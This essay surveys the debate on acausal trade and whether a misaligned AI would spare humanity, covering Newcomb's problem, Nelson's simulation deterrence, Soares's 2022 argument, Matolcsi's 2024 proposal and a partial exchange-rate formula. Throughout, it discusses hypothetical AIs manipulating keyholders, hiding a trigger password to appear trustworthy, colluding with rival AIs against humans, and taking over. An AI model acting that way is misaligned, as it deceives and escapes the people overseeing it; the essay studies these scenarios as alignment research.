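# Humanity's bargaining power in acausal trade across the multiverse

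## Trade between parties who can never meet

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot interact, in which each acts for the other because it predicts that the other does the same. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how agents ought to choose. One proposed use concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals do not include human welfare. Suppose that such an AI takes control of the world where people built it, and that in some other worlds people solved alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intended, and came to control large resources. Those people might reward the AI for leaving the humans in its world alive, by using some of their own world's resources for whatever the AI wants. The AI would never observe the reward, so it would have to infer that they would provide it, and they would have to infer that the AI had spared its humans.

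Writers disagree about how much humanity could gain from acausal trade, and some think it could gain almost nothing. Their disagreement is hard to follow without the decision theory behind it, which starts from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor sets two boxes in front of a person. Box A holds either $1 million or nothing, and box B holds $1,000. The person may take box A alone or both boxes. Before the person chooses, the predictor forecasts the choice and puts the $1 million in box A if it expects the person to take only that box. It leaves box A empty if it expects the person to take both.

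The argument for taking both boxes is that, whatever box A holds, the two together hold $1,000 more, so taking both "dominates" taking one. But dominance is a safe guide only when the state of the world does not depend on the act. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) illustrates this with a coat thief. Whether or not the police charge him, the thief is better off by one coat for having stolen it. But stealing makes the charge more likely, which may be reason enough not to steal.

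To decide, the agent must therefore know whether the contents of box A depend on the choice, in whatever sense of "depend" matters for choosing. Under causal decision theory, only what the choice can cause matters. The predictor finished its work before the choice began, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The predictor had to reason about the procedure to make its forecast, so an LDT agent asks what box A would hold if the procedure's output were "take one box", and what it would hold if the output were "take both".

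How good does the predictor have to be? Let *p* be the probability that its forecast is right, the same for either choice, and let each dollar be worth as much as the last. The expected winnings are then:

- one box: *p* × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking one box is better when 2*p* × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000, or when *p* is above 0.5005. Soares gives the same threshold, 50.05%, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). A predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is enough, because the prize is a thousand times the sum given up by taking one box.

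This result can be stated more generally. Let *s* be the amount by which taking one box raises the probability that the million is there. Taking one box gives up $1,000 for an expected gain of *s* × $1,000,000, so it is worthwhile when *s* is above 0.001. If the forecast is right with probability *p* whichever choice the agent makes, *s* is 2*p* − 1, and this threshold agrees with the earlier one. Taking one box can therefore be worthwhile even when the prediction is only slightly sensitive to the agent's choice.

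When the sensitivity is zero, though, there is no reason to take only one box. Soares imagines a being who puts money in both boxes whatever she expects the agent to do. An LDT agent takes both, because it takes just one box if and only if doing so goes with a fuller box.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to a trade

The prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a second chooser. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) describes a version in which a woman and her clone are under arrest and neither cares what happens to the other. If both confess, each serves five years. If both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing dominates because it shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, so two causal decision theorists confess and serve five years each. Two LDT agents who know that they share a decision procedure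 realize they will either both confess or both stay silent, so they stay silent and serve one year each.

The two agents can cooperate without being clones, as long as each can predict the other and each one's choice depends on what the other will do. An LDT agent defects against an opponent whose choice doesn't depend on its own, such as Soares's example of a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. But Soares adds that the agent would cooperate with the rock if it believed that only a tenth of its possible opponents were rocks and that the rest cooperated only with agents who would also cooperate with the rock. Its conduct towards rocks would then affect how the other opponents treat it. An LDT agent's choice in one encounter therefore depends on the whole range of encounters it expects.

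Philosophers dispute LDT. Schwarz, who refereed a paper on functional decision theory (the version of LDT that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend), thinks that a person already facing a blackmailer should clearly pay $1 to avoid ruin, even if people known to refuse are blackmailed less often. He also objects that the theory requires the agent to suppose something mathematically false, that a function has an output it doesn't have, and that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to compute probabilities under that supposition.

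Anyone who does accept LDT can easily extend the reasoning from the dilemma to a trade. Suppose two agents live in regions so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. One wants cathedrals and the other wants forests, and each cares about them wherever they are. The cathedral-lover's region happens to contain a planet covered with forest, and the forest-lover's region contains one covered with old cathedrals. Each agent could gain 1 unit of value by clearing its planet and using it for its own ends, but leaving the planet alone is worth 10 units to the other agent.

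| | The other spares its planet | The other clears its planet |
|---|---|---|
| Spare the planet | 10 | 0 |
| Clear the planet | 11 | 1 |

The numbers are the payoffs to the agent choosing the row, and they form a prisoner's dilemma. Clearing dominates, so two agents who reason by dominance get 1 each when they could have had 10. But an agent loses only 1 unit by sparing. If sparing raises the probability that the other agent spares by *s*, it brings an expected gain of 10*s*, so it is worthwhile when *s* is above one tenth. As in Newcomb's problem, an agent should accept a loss when the sensitivity times the benefit is larger than the loss. A trade with a lower ratio of benefit to loss needs a more reliable link between the two decisions, and a trade whose benefit is no larger than the loss is never worthwhile.

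The example assumes a lot, even though it needs no goodwill on either side. The forest-lover has to care about a forest it will never visit. Each agent has to work out, from its own region, what a stranger wants and whether it can provide any of it. Each also has to distinguish a partner that would really spare the planet from one that would only appear to, because if an agent would spare the planet in both cases, its partner has no reason to keep its side of the trade.

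### Branches, weight and the wider multiverse

Such parties might exist in different branches of the world under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Under this interpretation, when a quantum event can go either of two ways, it goes both ways, and history splits into branches that no longer have any practical influence on one another. In the debate over misaligned AI, branches where humans solved alignment and control large resources are called surviving branches, and those where a misaligned AI took over are called doomed branches.

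Quantum mechanics assigns each branch a number called its amplitude, and the squared size of the amplitude is the branch's weight, which some writers call its measure. Weight plays the role that probability plays in ordinary descriptions. A lopsided quantum coin with an amplitude of 0.8 for heads and 0.6 for tails produces a heads branch of weight 0.64 and a tails branch of weight 0.36. An agent that cares about both branches in proportion to their weight will value a forest in the heads branch nearly twice as much as the same forest in the tails branch. A gift made in the lighter branch must be correspondingly larger to match one made in the heavier branch. What the inhabitants of surviving branches can offer therefore depends heavily on how much weight those branches have relative to the doomed ones.

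Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, uses "multiverse" for any physical theory that implies a sufficiently large universe with many agents in it, including a universe that is simply infinite in space. In such a universe, alien civilisations and the AIs they built could also be trading partners, in addition to agents in other quantum branches. Physics provides no equivalent of squared amplitude for comparing distant regions of space, so an agent that trades across them has to choose its own weighting.

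### Caring about a branch one is not in

Such a trade could fall apart once an AI has taken over its world. The AI then knows that it has won, so it is unclear why it would still consider worlds in which it lost.

In Schwarz's version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes are transparent, so the person can see the million before choosing and would certainly gain an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. An agent that follows functional decision theory still takes only the million, reasoning that a procedure that takes both would probably have led the predictor to leave that box empty. Such an agent is updateless, meaning it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which world it is in. An agent that updates treats the visible million as settled when it chooses.

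The same difference decides whether an agent gives up resources for anything in another branch. Suppose a fair quantum coin determines which of two parties gets a region holding 100 units of resources. Each party values 100 units at 100 and 99 units at 99, but values a single unit at 10 because it cares greatly about having something rather than nothing. If both follow a policy that the winner gives the loser one unit, each party's expected value before the toss is half of 99 plus half of 10, or 54.5. If neither follows it, each party's expected value is half of 100, or 50, so both would agree to the policy before the toss.

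After the coin lands, one party finds that it has won. If it updates on this and cares only about its own branch, it ignores the branch in which it lost, compares 99 with 100, and keeps everything. The other party can predict this, so it also keeps everything in the branch where it wins. Each party's expected payoff, as calculated before the toss, is then 4.5 units lower than if both had agreed to hand over the unit and done so. An updateless winner still gives the losing branch a weight of one half, so it hands over the unit even though it knows it will get nothing back in its own branch.

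Updating does not always end the trade, however. A paperclipper, the standard example of a misaligned AI, wants only as many paperclips as possible. If it wants them in every branch, it will still value paperclips made for it elsewhere after it learns which branch it occupies, so it can keep trading. The trade is seriously threatened when an agent both updates on its victory and cares only about the branch in which it won. Whether an actual AI would do both is an open question. The same question applies to the humans who would have to carry out their side of the trade, since they will also know by then that they survived.

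### Where the hope came from

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed an early version of the scheme on the SL4 mailing list, using simulations to deter a rogue AI that nobody had yet built. He imagined that in 2040 either a friendly AI would arrive or a rogue one, whose only goal was to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places and which would turn the Earth into computing machinery to do it. Someone in 2007 publicly promises that, if the friendly AI arrives, he will ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have come instead, with the same beliefs, goals and observations, and to run it until it decides whether to destroy mankind. He will switch the copy off with its calculation unfinished if it attacks, and let it finish if it holds back. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure whether it was the original or the copy, and might hold back for that reason. In Nelson's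 second proposal, the promise-maker would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then act as if he had made that one.

Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* (2007) lists six ways the plan could fail. For instance, the AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation. Nelson judged the chance of success to be small, though not negligible, and thought the attempt might still be worth making given the stakes. In a comment on the post, Michael Vassar added that people might be unable to bind themselves to running the simulations once they had a friendly AI, a worry that has outlasted the plan. He also suggested that an AI might value outcomes by the fraction of the possible payoff they secured, in which case a small share of the available resources would matter little to it.

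The proposal works only on an AI that cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. Some later readers noticed that a direct trade could work without this uncertainty. An AI that knew whether it was in a simulation might still spare its humans in return for a calculation that a friendly AI performs in another branch, provided that it trusted the friendly AI to perform it and valued results in other branches.

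Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an idea similar to Nelson's, called "anthropic capture". *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises it: an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. The guide lists this among methods for limiting what an AI can do, along with confining the AI and setting tripwires. That makes it a way to control an AI rather than a bargain between two parties who both know the terms.

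Oesterheld's 2017 paper does not use the simulations. It starts from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, which holds that one should cooperate with sufficiently similar reasoners because one's own cooperation makes theirs more likely. Suppose twenty people receive the same letter. Each can answer C, which gives every other participant $2, or D, which gives the person answering $5. Each gets $5 if all answer D and $38 if all answer C. Answering D earns a participant $5 more whatever the others do, yet it is a poor choice for people who think alike. By the rule above, C is the better choice if it raises the probability that each of the others answers C by more than about 13 percentage points.

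Oesterheld then applies the game to a multiverse. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can gain 1 more unit for her own cause, or she can produce 100 units for distant agents who value art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art faces the reverse choice, in an interesting world full of misery that it could relieve at little loss to its own cause. If the two reason alike, generosity from one is evidence of generosity from the other. Unlike trade, Oesterheld's scheme requires no reciprocity. He argues that one should benefit even those who can do nothing in return, since one's choice may be correlated with the choices of others who can. From this he derives a rule for weighing everyone's values together. The scheme proposed for misaligned AIs is narrower, because in it a particular party rewards a particular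 kind of conduct.

Oesterheld's line of work later became known as "evidential cooperation in large worlds". Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists papers on it as recent as 2025, but notes that the subject is not a current research priority for the organisation. By 2022, the more specific hope that a paperclipper would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons was common enough among people who knew LDT that Soares wrote a post against it.

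## Soares's 2022 argument that humans get nothing by default

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares argues that people who expect a paperclipper to give humans a few stars have misunderstood logical decision theory (LDT). They infer that LDT agents are friendly because such agents cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma. He replies that a paperclipper cooperates only when doing so gets it more paperclips.

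Soares thinks that the humans who build a misaligned AI will probably resemble the rock with "cooperate" written on it. Suppose they release a paperclipper because a competitor is close behind, or because nobody manages to stop the release. They would have released it no matter how it was going to treat them, so it gains nothing by treating them well, and it turns them into paperclips. He expects things to go wrong at this stage, before anyone has tried to bargain.

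An LDT agent does spare a cooperate-rock if enough other players would punish it for exploiting one, but Soares weights those players by wealth, measured in the paperclips they could provide. An AI that takes everything from its makers might gain half the universe-shard, his term for the part of the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and hold. Players who disapproved would together have to offer more than that, and he doubts that many would disapprove. One commenter questioned the first of these claims, since a typical misaligned AI might consider what distant aliens could offer to be worth many universes.

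### The paperclipper in a box

Humans who could refuse to release an AI would have something to bargain with. Soares imagines a paperclipper locked in a box and a person who holds the key. The AI gets nothing unless she opens the box, and if she does, it could take half of the universe-shard and spend the other half on what humans want. Soares first answers that the AI would manipulate her into opening it. He adds that in reality some bureaucratic process would hold the key and would release the AI because of competition. He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that nobody can manipulate her and that the choice is entirely hers.

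She still has to work out whether this AI would hand over half of the shard. Suppose she studies it, understands part of it, and estimates a 50% chance that it will. Humanity can then expect a quarter of the shard, which is better than she expects from the next AI that somebody builds, so she opens the box. Much later, the AI considers whether its decision could have affected hers. It could not have, because she would have made the same estimate, and so opened the box, for an AI that was certain to betray her. An AI that keeps the whole shard makes twice as many paperclips as one that hands over half.

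Let *q* be the probability that the person in Soares's story releases an AI that will keep its promise to give her a share *f* of the universe-shard, and *r* the probability that she releases one that will break it. An AI that keeps the promise can expect *q*(1 − *f*) of the shard, and one that breaks it can expect *r*. Keeping the promise is better only when *f* is less than (*q* − *r*)/*q*. If the promised share is one half, she must be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a dishonest one. She can't tell them apart, so *q* equals *r* and the AI has no reason to give her any share.

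The AI would therefore benefit from being "legible", meaning that the human could predict its behavior by examining how it works. It would benefit even more from seeming legible while planning to betray her. In Soares's example, the AI hides a password, "potato", in a part of its mind that humans find obscure. It cooperates with anyone who understands it well enough to find the password and defects against everyone else. An alien superintelligence finds the password, so the AI cooperates with it. The human sees a mind that mostly looks trustworthy, with a few parts she doesn't understand, and lets the AI out. The AI can then keep the humans' half of the shard without losing its more capable trading partners.

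Because of this possibility, a partial understanding of the AI is not enough. If nobody can interpret its mind, an AI that planned to betray us could make any argument for its honesty that an honest one could. Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, was more hopeful about tools for eliciting what an AI knows, and thought they could make the human's decision depend on the AI's decision in the right way. This would require the AI to remain comprehensible for a while. Noosphere89 gave only a 2–3% chance that the first artificial general intelligence would rapidly improve itself beyond human understanding, and also thought that escaping from a box would be harder than Soares supposes.

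### Underbidding by the next AI

Even if the person could verify the AI's intentions, the AI might get a better offer from another AI. Soares mentions this briefly, and a commenter works through an example. AI A is in the box and wants paperclips. AI B, which another laboratory is about to release, wants staples. Each has linear values, meaning that it values each additional unit of resources as much as the last. The humans demand half the universe for letting A out. But A can refuse, knowing that B will come into existence instead, and make an acausal deal in which B rewards it for refusing.

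| | Paperclips | Staples | Human aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts the humans' terms | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A refuses, and B pays A | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Both AIs prefer the second row. The humans can't avoid this by asking for less, because the two AIs can split between themselves whatever share the humans ask for. The humans have no part in the deal because they don't control what B does once it is free.

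The example assumes that somebody will release B if A stays in its box, and that the AIs can verify each other's intentions when the humans can't. The same commenter thought that humans could get small concessions in a world where the boxes were perfect, nobody could manipulate the humans, and the humans fully understood any AI that tried to be legible. Soares objected that the inhabitants of such a world would have no need to bargain.

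### Why verification would make the bargain unnecessary

The humans also have to specify what they want from the trade. Soares supposes, for simplicity, that they want diamonds and ask for "four carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern". An English phrase doesn't determine which of the AI's own concepts the bargain refers to, and many nearby concepts would be worthless to the humans. Asking for whatever is good is harder still. Showing the AI labelled examples of good and bad outcomes may not help, because people will have labelled some bad outcomes "good" after being deceived by appearances. An AI that checks the labels could conclude that it is meant to produce whatever people would label good.

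A commenter objected that a superintelligence would know what people had meant, probably better than they did. The reply in the thread was that Soares is asking which concept the examples pick out, regardless of what the people who provided them intended. An AI can understand what its makers wanted without agreeing to provide it.

To make the bargain, humans must confirm that the AI has the right concept, that it has committed itself to act on it, and that no hidden part of its mind will later cancel the commitment. Soares argues that people who could do all this could instead look for an AI with the simpler property of giving them good things unconditionally. They could build a superintelligence with arbitrary goals and keep it suspended unless it wrote the code for a new AI. They would then check that the new AI would spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humanity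 would want on reflection. If the first AI refused, they could store it and try another.

The commenter who worked out the underbidding example thought this last step was too easy. All the AIs that the humans might create could adopt a policy of refusing anything less than half of the universe and sharing the proceeds among their goals. Each would expect to get more this way than by accepting a tiny share when its turn came, and the humans would run out of AIs willing to accept 0.1%. This objection weakens Soares's alternative, but it also worsens the humans' bargaining position. Soares grants that building an aligned AI would take significantly more work than verifying a bargain, so there might be a time when people could verify a bargain but not yet build an aligned AI. He thinks that people with that much skill would do better to finish the work of building one.

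### Wei Dai and Yudkowsky on where the hope came from

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, suggested in the comments that Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the hope Soares was arguing against. About fifteen years earlier, the two had discussed a game in which only "smart" players can tell which rounds are private. Yudkowsky had argued that smart players should cooperate even in the private rounds, because the other players could predict a policy of defecting in private without knowing which rounds were private. Wei Dai took this to imply that humans could cooperate with an LDT agent in a single prisoner's dilemma. On this reasoning, if alignment turned out to be unsolvable, humans should "cooperate" by building a misaligned superintelligence, and it should "cooperate" by treating them well.

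Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever called LDT agents friendly. He thought he would have said that they coordinate well with each other, "and not so with us". The less capable players he had in mind couldn't tell which rounds were private but could otherwise simulate their opponents faithfully, which humans can't do. He apologised for the possible misunderstanding and said he had not realised that the discussion was about humans. Wei Dai replied by citing an old comment in which Yudkowsky had discussed a game between a smart player and Wei Dai himself.

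Another participant defended Yudkowsky by arguing that humans can't make the decision to build an AI depend on how it will behave, and so are in the position of the cooperate-rock. The participant expected that an AI would gladly trade with humans who could reliably predict its behavior, but thought that acquiring this ability might be harder than aligning the AI directly. Wei Dai largely agreed about humans' present abilities, and said that Yudkowsky had once been too optimistic about them. By the end, the two disagreed mainly about what Yudkowsky used to believe.

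### Rewards paid out of the AI's own gift

Other proposals try to influence the AI through simulations, as Nelson's did in 2007. One is to train it in a series of increasingly large simulated worlds, so that it is never sure it has reached the real one. Soares thinks the AI could tell, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation its makers could run, as well as an explanation of how the AI came to exist. The AI could also make superhumanly clever trades on the stock market and see whether the market reacted as a billion real people would.

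A second proposal has humans run the simulations later, with resources that the AI leaves them. They promise that if it leaves them half of the universe-shard, they will run many copies of it in its present situation and reward it with paperclips if the copies are generous. As in Nelson's plan, the AI's uncertainty about being a copy might make it generous. Soares evaluates the plan by counting paperclips, supposing that the humans pay out 1% of the shard:

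- If the AI takes everything, the humans have no resources with which to run copies, and the whole shard becomes paperclips. The total is 1.
- If the AI leaves half, it makes paperclips from its own half and the humans add 1%. The total is 0.5 + 0.01, or 0.51.

A paperclipper therefore takes everything. More generally, if it leaves the humans a share *h* and they return *r*, the total is 1 − *h* + *r*, which is below 1 whenever the humans keep anything for themselves (*r* < *h*). The number of copies makes no difference, since the AI cares about how many paperclips exist, not how many of its copies receive some. Asking for less doesn't help either, because even if *h* is a trillionth, the total is below 1 when the humans keep any of it.

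Matolcsi (2024), in *You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, accepts this argument and proposes that the compensation come instead from worlds where humans solved alignment.

### Why an LDT agent ignores some simulation schemes

The number of copies would matter to an AI that cared only about its own sensory rewards. Soares doubts that anyone could reliably build such an AI, but he considers a plan for dealing with one. In the few futures where humans survive, they run a vast number of copies of the AI and give a reward of 0 to every copy that betrays them. Suppose there are 999 copies for each original. An AI that betrays the humans gets a reward of 1 if it is the original and 0 if it is a copy, for an average of 0.001. Soares supposes that its average reward is 0.5 if it gives them half of the universe, so giving in looks much better.

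Soares says that an LDT agent would still refuse. The humans are offering to make things worse for both the AI and themselves to change what it does, which he regards as a threat in the technical sense. LDT agents choose policies, and a policy of giving in to threats invites more of them. If the AI is known to refuse, people who make threats only because they might work have no reason to make the copies. The AI would then probably exist just once, with a reward of 1.

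The humans could answer that they will punish the copies whether or not the threat works. But if the AI gave in to anyone who seemed that stubborn, Soares argues, other agents would have a reason to damage their own minds to become equally stubborn, and to hide that they had done it on purpose. He also thinks the humans undermine their threat by making it in the hope that it will work. To move an LDT agent, he says, they would have to be certain that the threat would fail and carry it out anyway.

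The strength of this argument depends on whom the AI expects to meet. Soares concedes that yielding could be the right policy in a world where nobody would imitate the stubborn humans, and he calls his view of the actual world a "pretty-strong guess". The word "threat" is also hard to define. One commenter noted that if an AI will kill people unless they give it something, it is in a sense threatening them. And if Schwarz is right that a person already facing a blackmailer should pay, an AI that reasoned as he does might give in to a threat. Few people in the debate want to rely on such threats, however. Matolcsi rejects them mainly on moral grounds, and would reward cooperative AIs while giving the others a server to run on.

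### The value of one star system

Soares mostly discusses half of the universe-shard, but near the end of the post he considers a request for a single star system, about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe's resources. By the condition for the boxed AI, giving up the star system is worthwhile if it makes release more likely by a proportion larger than 10⁻²⁴. To refuse, the AI would have to be almost perfectly certain that the human's decision did not depend on its own.

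Soares thinks it could be. He equates the required confidence with the evidence from about 75 independent coin tosses, which would all come up heads with probability 2⁻⁷⁵. (This is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³, and getting down to 10⁻²⁴ takes 80 tosses, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) With a star system at stake, a superintelligence could devote enormous resources to the question. It could scan human brains, or establish that the person never noticed the password and had been examining the wrong part of its code.

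Soares agrees that people who inspect AIs would probably be more likely to approve aligned ones. But the relevant probability concerns one particular AI. A misaligned AI gains from paying only if the human inspecting it would have kept it locked up had its code implied that it would betray them.

A commenter doubted that the theory settles how small this probability is. One AI might regard its choice as linked to that of anyone who reasons even roughly as it does, while another might see a link only with near-perfect copies of itself. Both could be consistent, just as agents with different values can be. The first AI would find some link to the human's decision, and that link could easily be stronger than 10⁻²⁴. But the commenter didn't think this would help humans, because humans couldn't control the link's direction and a faint link is as likely to favor cruelty as kindness.

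All of this assumes that the AI values every unit of resources equally. Soares concedes that its real goal might have diminishing returns. An AI that wanted to protect its reward signal, for example, would use most of its resources for defence, but the last star system would add very little to its security. It might do better using that star system to bet on the small chance that humans were simulating it and would reward it. Soares agrees that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star. He allows that his numbers could be wrong and that the AI might leave people a few kilograms of matter on which to run as computer programs. But he guesses that it would leave nothing, since somebody would still have to give it more of what it wants in return.

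### Half of the universe or a tiny fraction

The most direct reply to the post was a comment that accepted most of its reasoning. The post's main target was the claim that a misaligned AI is somewhat likely to spend at least a tiny fraction of its resources, between a millionth and a trillionth, on what living humans want. The commenter agreed that decision theory won't get humans a large fraction of the universe, but thought the post failed to refute this claim. According to the commenter, Soares switched partway through to arguing about half of the universe, and when he returned to small shares, he almost admitted that they were plausible.

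On Soares's figures, even a trillionth is about a trillion star systems. Several of his objections still apply to such a small request. A second AI can offer to accept less, whatever share humans ask for, and humans can't trade for a trillionth using resources that the AI has given them. But a small share makes it much easier for someone else to trade on humanity's behalf. No outside party is likely to offer half a universe of paperclips for humanity's sake, but many could offer a trillionth of one.

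Yudkowsky argues against the idea that an AI would give something up merely because it was small. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he puts the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. For an AI collecting all of the Sun's energy, leaving Earth its sunlight would be like Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, giving a stranger $77, which he does not do. The comparison is an argument against expecting a gift, but the commenter's case includes trade, and Arnault presumably would pay $77 for something worth $100 to him.

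In his later post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares also rejects the hope that an AI might leave people something because it cared about them slightly. He argues that making an AI care even "a tiny bit" is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

The commenter did not think a tiny share would make a takeover safe. An AI willing to spend a little on humans could still kill hundreds of millions of them in a conflict, or while racing against other misaligned AIs. It might then round up most of the survivors and let them choose between being frozen and being killed.

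### The position in 2025

Soares and Yudkowsky restated their view in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its page *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* considers a laboratory negotiating with its own AI while a reckless developer is two months from building another. The second AI would wipe out humanity and destroy the first AI, so the first has every reason to make an honest deal. Soares and Yudkowsky grant that it might even be able to bind itself to the deal. But the humans couldn't tell a real commitment from a false or mistaken claim of one, so they would be just as likely to release an AI that was going to break its word.

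The page compares humans to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so paying $8,000 makes sense if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. Estimating that chance from the proportion of honest dealers may mislead the buyer, because some dealers are honest only with mechanics. When they recognise a buyer who can't judge a car, they bring out a broken one. According to Soares and Yudkowsky, a superintelligence would treat humans the same way while keeping its deals with other superintelligences.

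They support the second half of this claim with work by their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2014 its researchers studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even when their programmers used different languages. Another program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with opponents that provably cooperate with it, but defects against some that are easy to exploit. Reading an AI is harder than reading these programs, because humans would have to predict the decisions of the superintelligence it later became. Even an AI that sincerely meant to keep its promise might not know what it would later decide.

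The supplement also denies that an AI would keep its word out of honour. Humans evolved a dislike of cheating because they dealt with the same people repeatedly, but they have still often broken agreements with those who could no longer resist them. Soares and Yudkowsky think weaker AIs might keep deals, especially after training to talk like honourable people, but expect them to stop doing so as they become superintelligent. They conclude that a superintelligence would not give up resources, "even in small quantities", to keep a promise to humans.

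*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* is nearly as sceptical about distant rewards. It says an AI might see some tiny chance that other powerful beings want it to treat humans well. But the AI would have to weigh this against the resources that humans control on Earth, which would be especially useful to it at the start of its expansion. The AI would also have to consider equally remote possibilities, such as an alien who would be upset if it let humans live.

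Soares and Yudkowsky don't claim to be certain that everyone would die. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they compare their book's title to a warning shouted at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend's life and leave them paralysed from the neck down, but nobody would mention this possibility before telling the friend to put the poison down.

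## The price of sparing humanity, paid from another branch

Humans can reward a paperclipper only with resources it could never have taken, and people in surviving branches have such resources. In September 2024, Matolcsi described how those people might use them. He doesn't claim the idea is new, since he had heard parts of it from various people, but he had not found a concrete version in writing.

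### Ten planets for each AI that spares its humans

Matolcsi assumes humans eventually create an aligned superintelligence and settle a large part of the universe. He proposes that they spend a small fraction of it on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to fool a young AI that is just clever enough to take over its world and has not yet built far more capable successors. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the humans could set aside real planets, let life evolve there under a sky of fake stars, and watch through tiny robots.

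When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the humans observe what it does. To earn a reward, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm them. It must leave people free to live on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only to stop them from wiping themselves out. The AI must make this change before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is a simulation.

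If the AI does all this, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, which it may use for anything except torturing sentient beings. If it harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

Now suppose that a misaligned AI takes over a real world. If surviving civilisations run many of these simulations, most AIs in its position are in one, so it should think it probably is too. A paperclipper that spares its humans loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. It can still conquer the rest of the universe. As it expands, it will become more confident that its world is real, since nobody is likely to simulate so much space, but by then it will have rewritten its code to keep sparing humans.

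Matolcsi's base rate is ten planets, which he would reduce in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would still give two planets to an AI that permanently left some humans alive and free, or to one that killed everyone but ran their minds as computer programs, as long as the copies had experiences like those of living people. He would add another ten planets for improvements to Earth that he later approved of and that its inhabitants didn't really mind.

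He hoped to get more from an AI that wanted only to survive, or to finish a large but limited task, since it would have little use for a whole universe. In the simulations, the humans would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to a new AI aligned with humanity. They would give it a 50% chance of survival if it merely left people alone, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them unnecessarily. In the comments, he conceded that this part would probably fail because others could simulate the same AI and offer it different deals.

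The humans also have duties to the beings they create, all of whom should end up glad to exist. Matolcsi would prefer the people in the simulations to be unconscious, or to be played by actors from outside, and would otherwise give them an afterlife. The simulated AIs can't all be unconscious, because then a conscious AI in a real world could infer that its world was real.

### From a simulation to a trade

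Matolcsi regards this proposal as essentially an acausal trade, in which an AI in a doomed branch gives up a planet and humans in a surviving branch give more planets to a similar AI. He finds the simulations easier to reason about, but says the idea of a trade is a useful reminder that someone has to give up resources. The title of his post, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, takes the word "bamboozle" from Soares, who had used it for schemes of this kind. Matolcsi admits in a footnote that the proposal contains no clever trick.

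In the scheme that Soares rejected in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, any paperclips that the humans made came out of the AI's own gift, which is why the total fell from 1 to 0.51. Matolcsi's payment comes from a branch that the AI never controlled. Suppose that surviving branches have a tenth of the total weight, that doomed branches have the rest, and that each branch holds 1 unit of resources. The paperclips in all branches, counted by weight, are then:

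- If the AIs take everything, 0.9, since the surviving humans have no reason to make any.
- If each AI gives up a fraction *c* and each surviving civilisation pays ten times as much, 0.9(1 − *c*) + 0.1 × 10*c*, or 0.9 + 0.1*c*.

The second total is slightly larger, so a paperclipper should spare its humans.

Both sides can gain because they value planets differently. To a paperclipper, each planet is worth the same number of paperclips. A person who mainly wants her friends and their children not to be killed may value the Earth in a doomed branch far more than ten empty planets in her own. Someone who values every planet equally, because each could hold the same amount of happiness, loses from the trade. Matolcsi accepts this and relies on enough people caring more about saving the Earth in the doomed branch.

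### The exchange rate between branches

The ratio of ten planets for one is made up, as Matolcsi says. The right ratio depends on how much weight the surviving branches have. Nobody in the thread writes out a general formula, so the one below is a reconstruction from the debate.

Let *s* now stand for the surviving branches' share of the total weight (and no longer for the sensitivity of a prediction). Let *c* be the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up to spare its humans, and *f* the fraction of theirs that survivors pay. Counted by weight, the AIs lose (1 − *s*)*c* by sparing humans and gain *sf* from the payments. The trade is worthwhile for them when the gain is at least as large as the loss:

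*f* ≥ *c*(1 − *s*)/*s*

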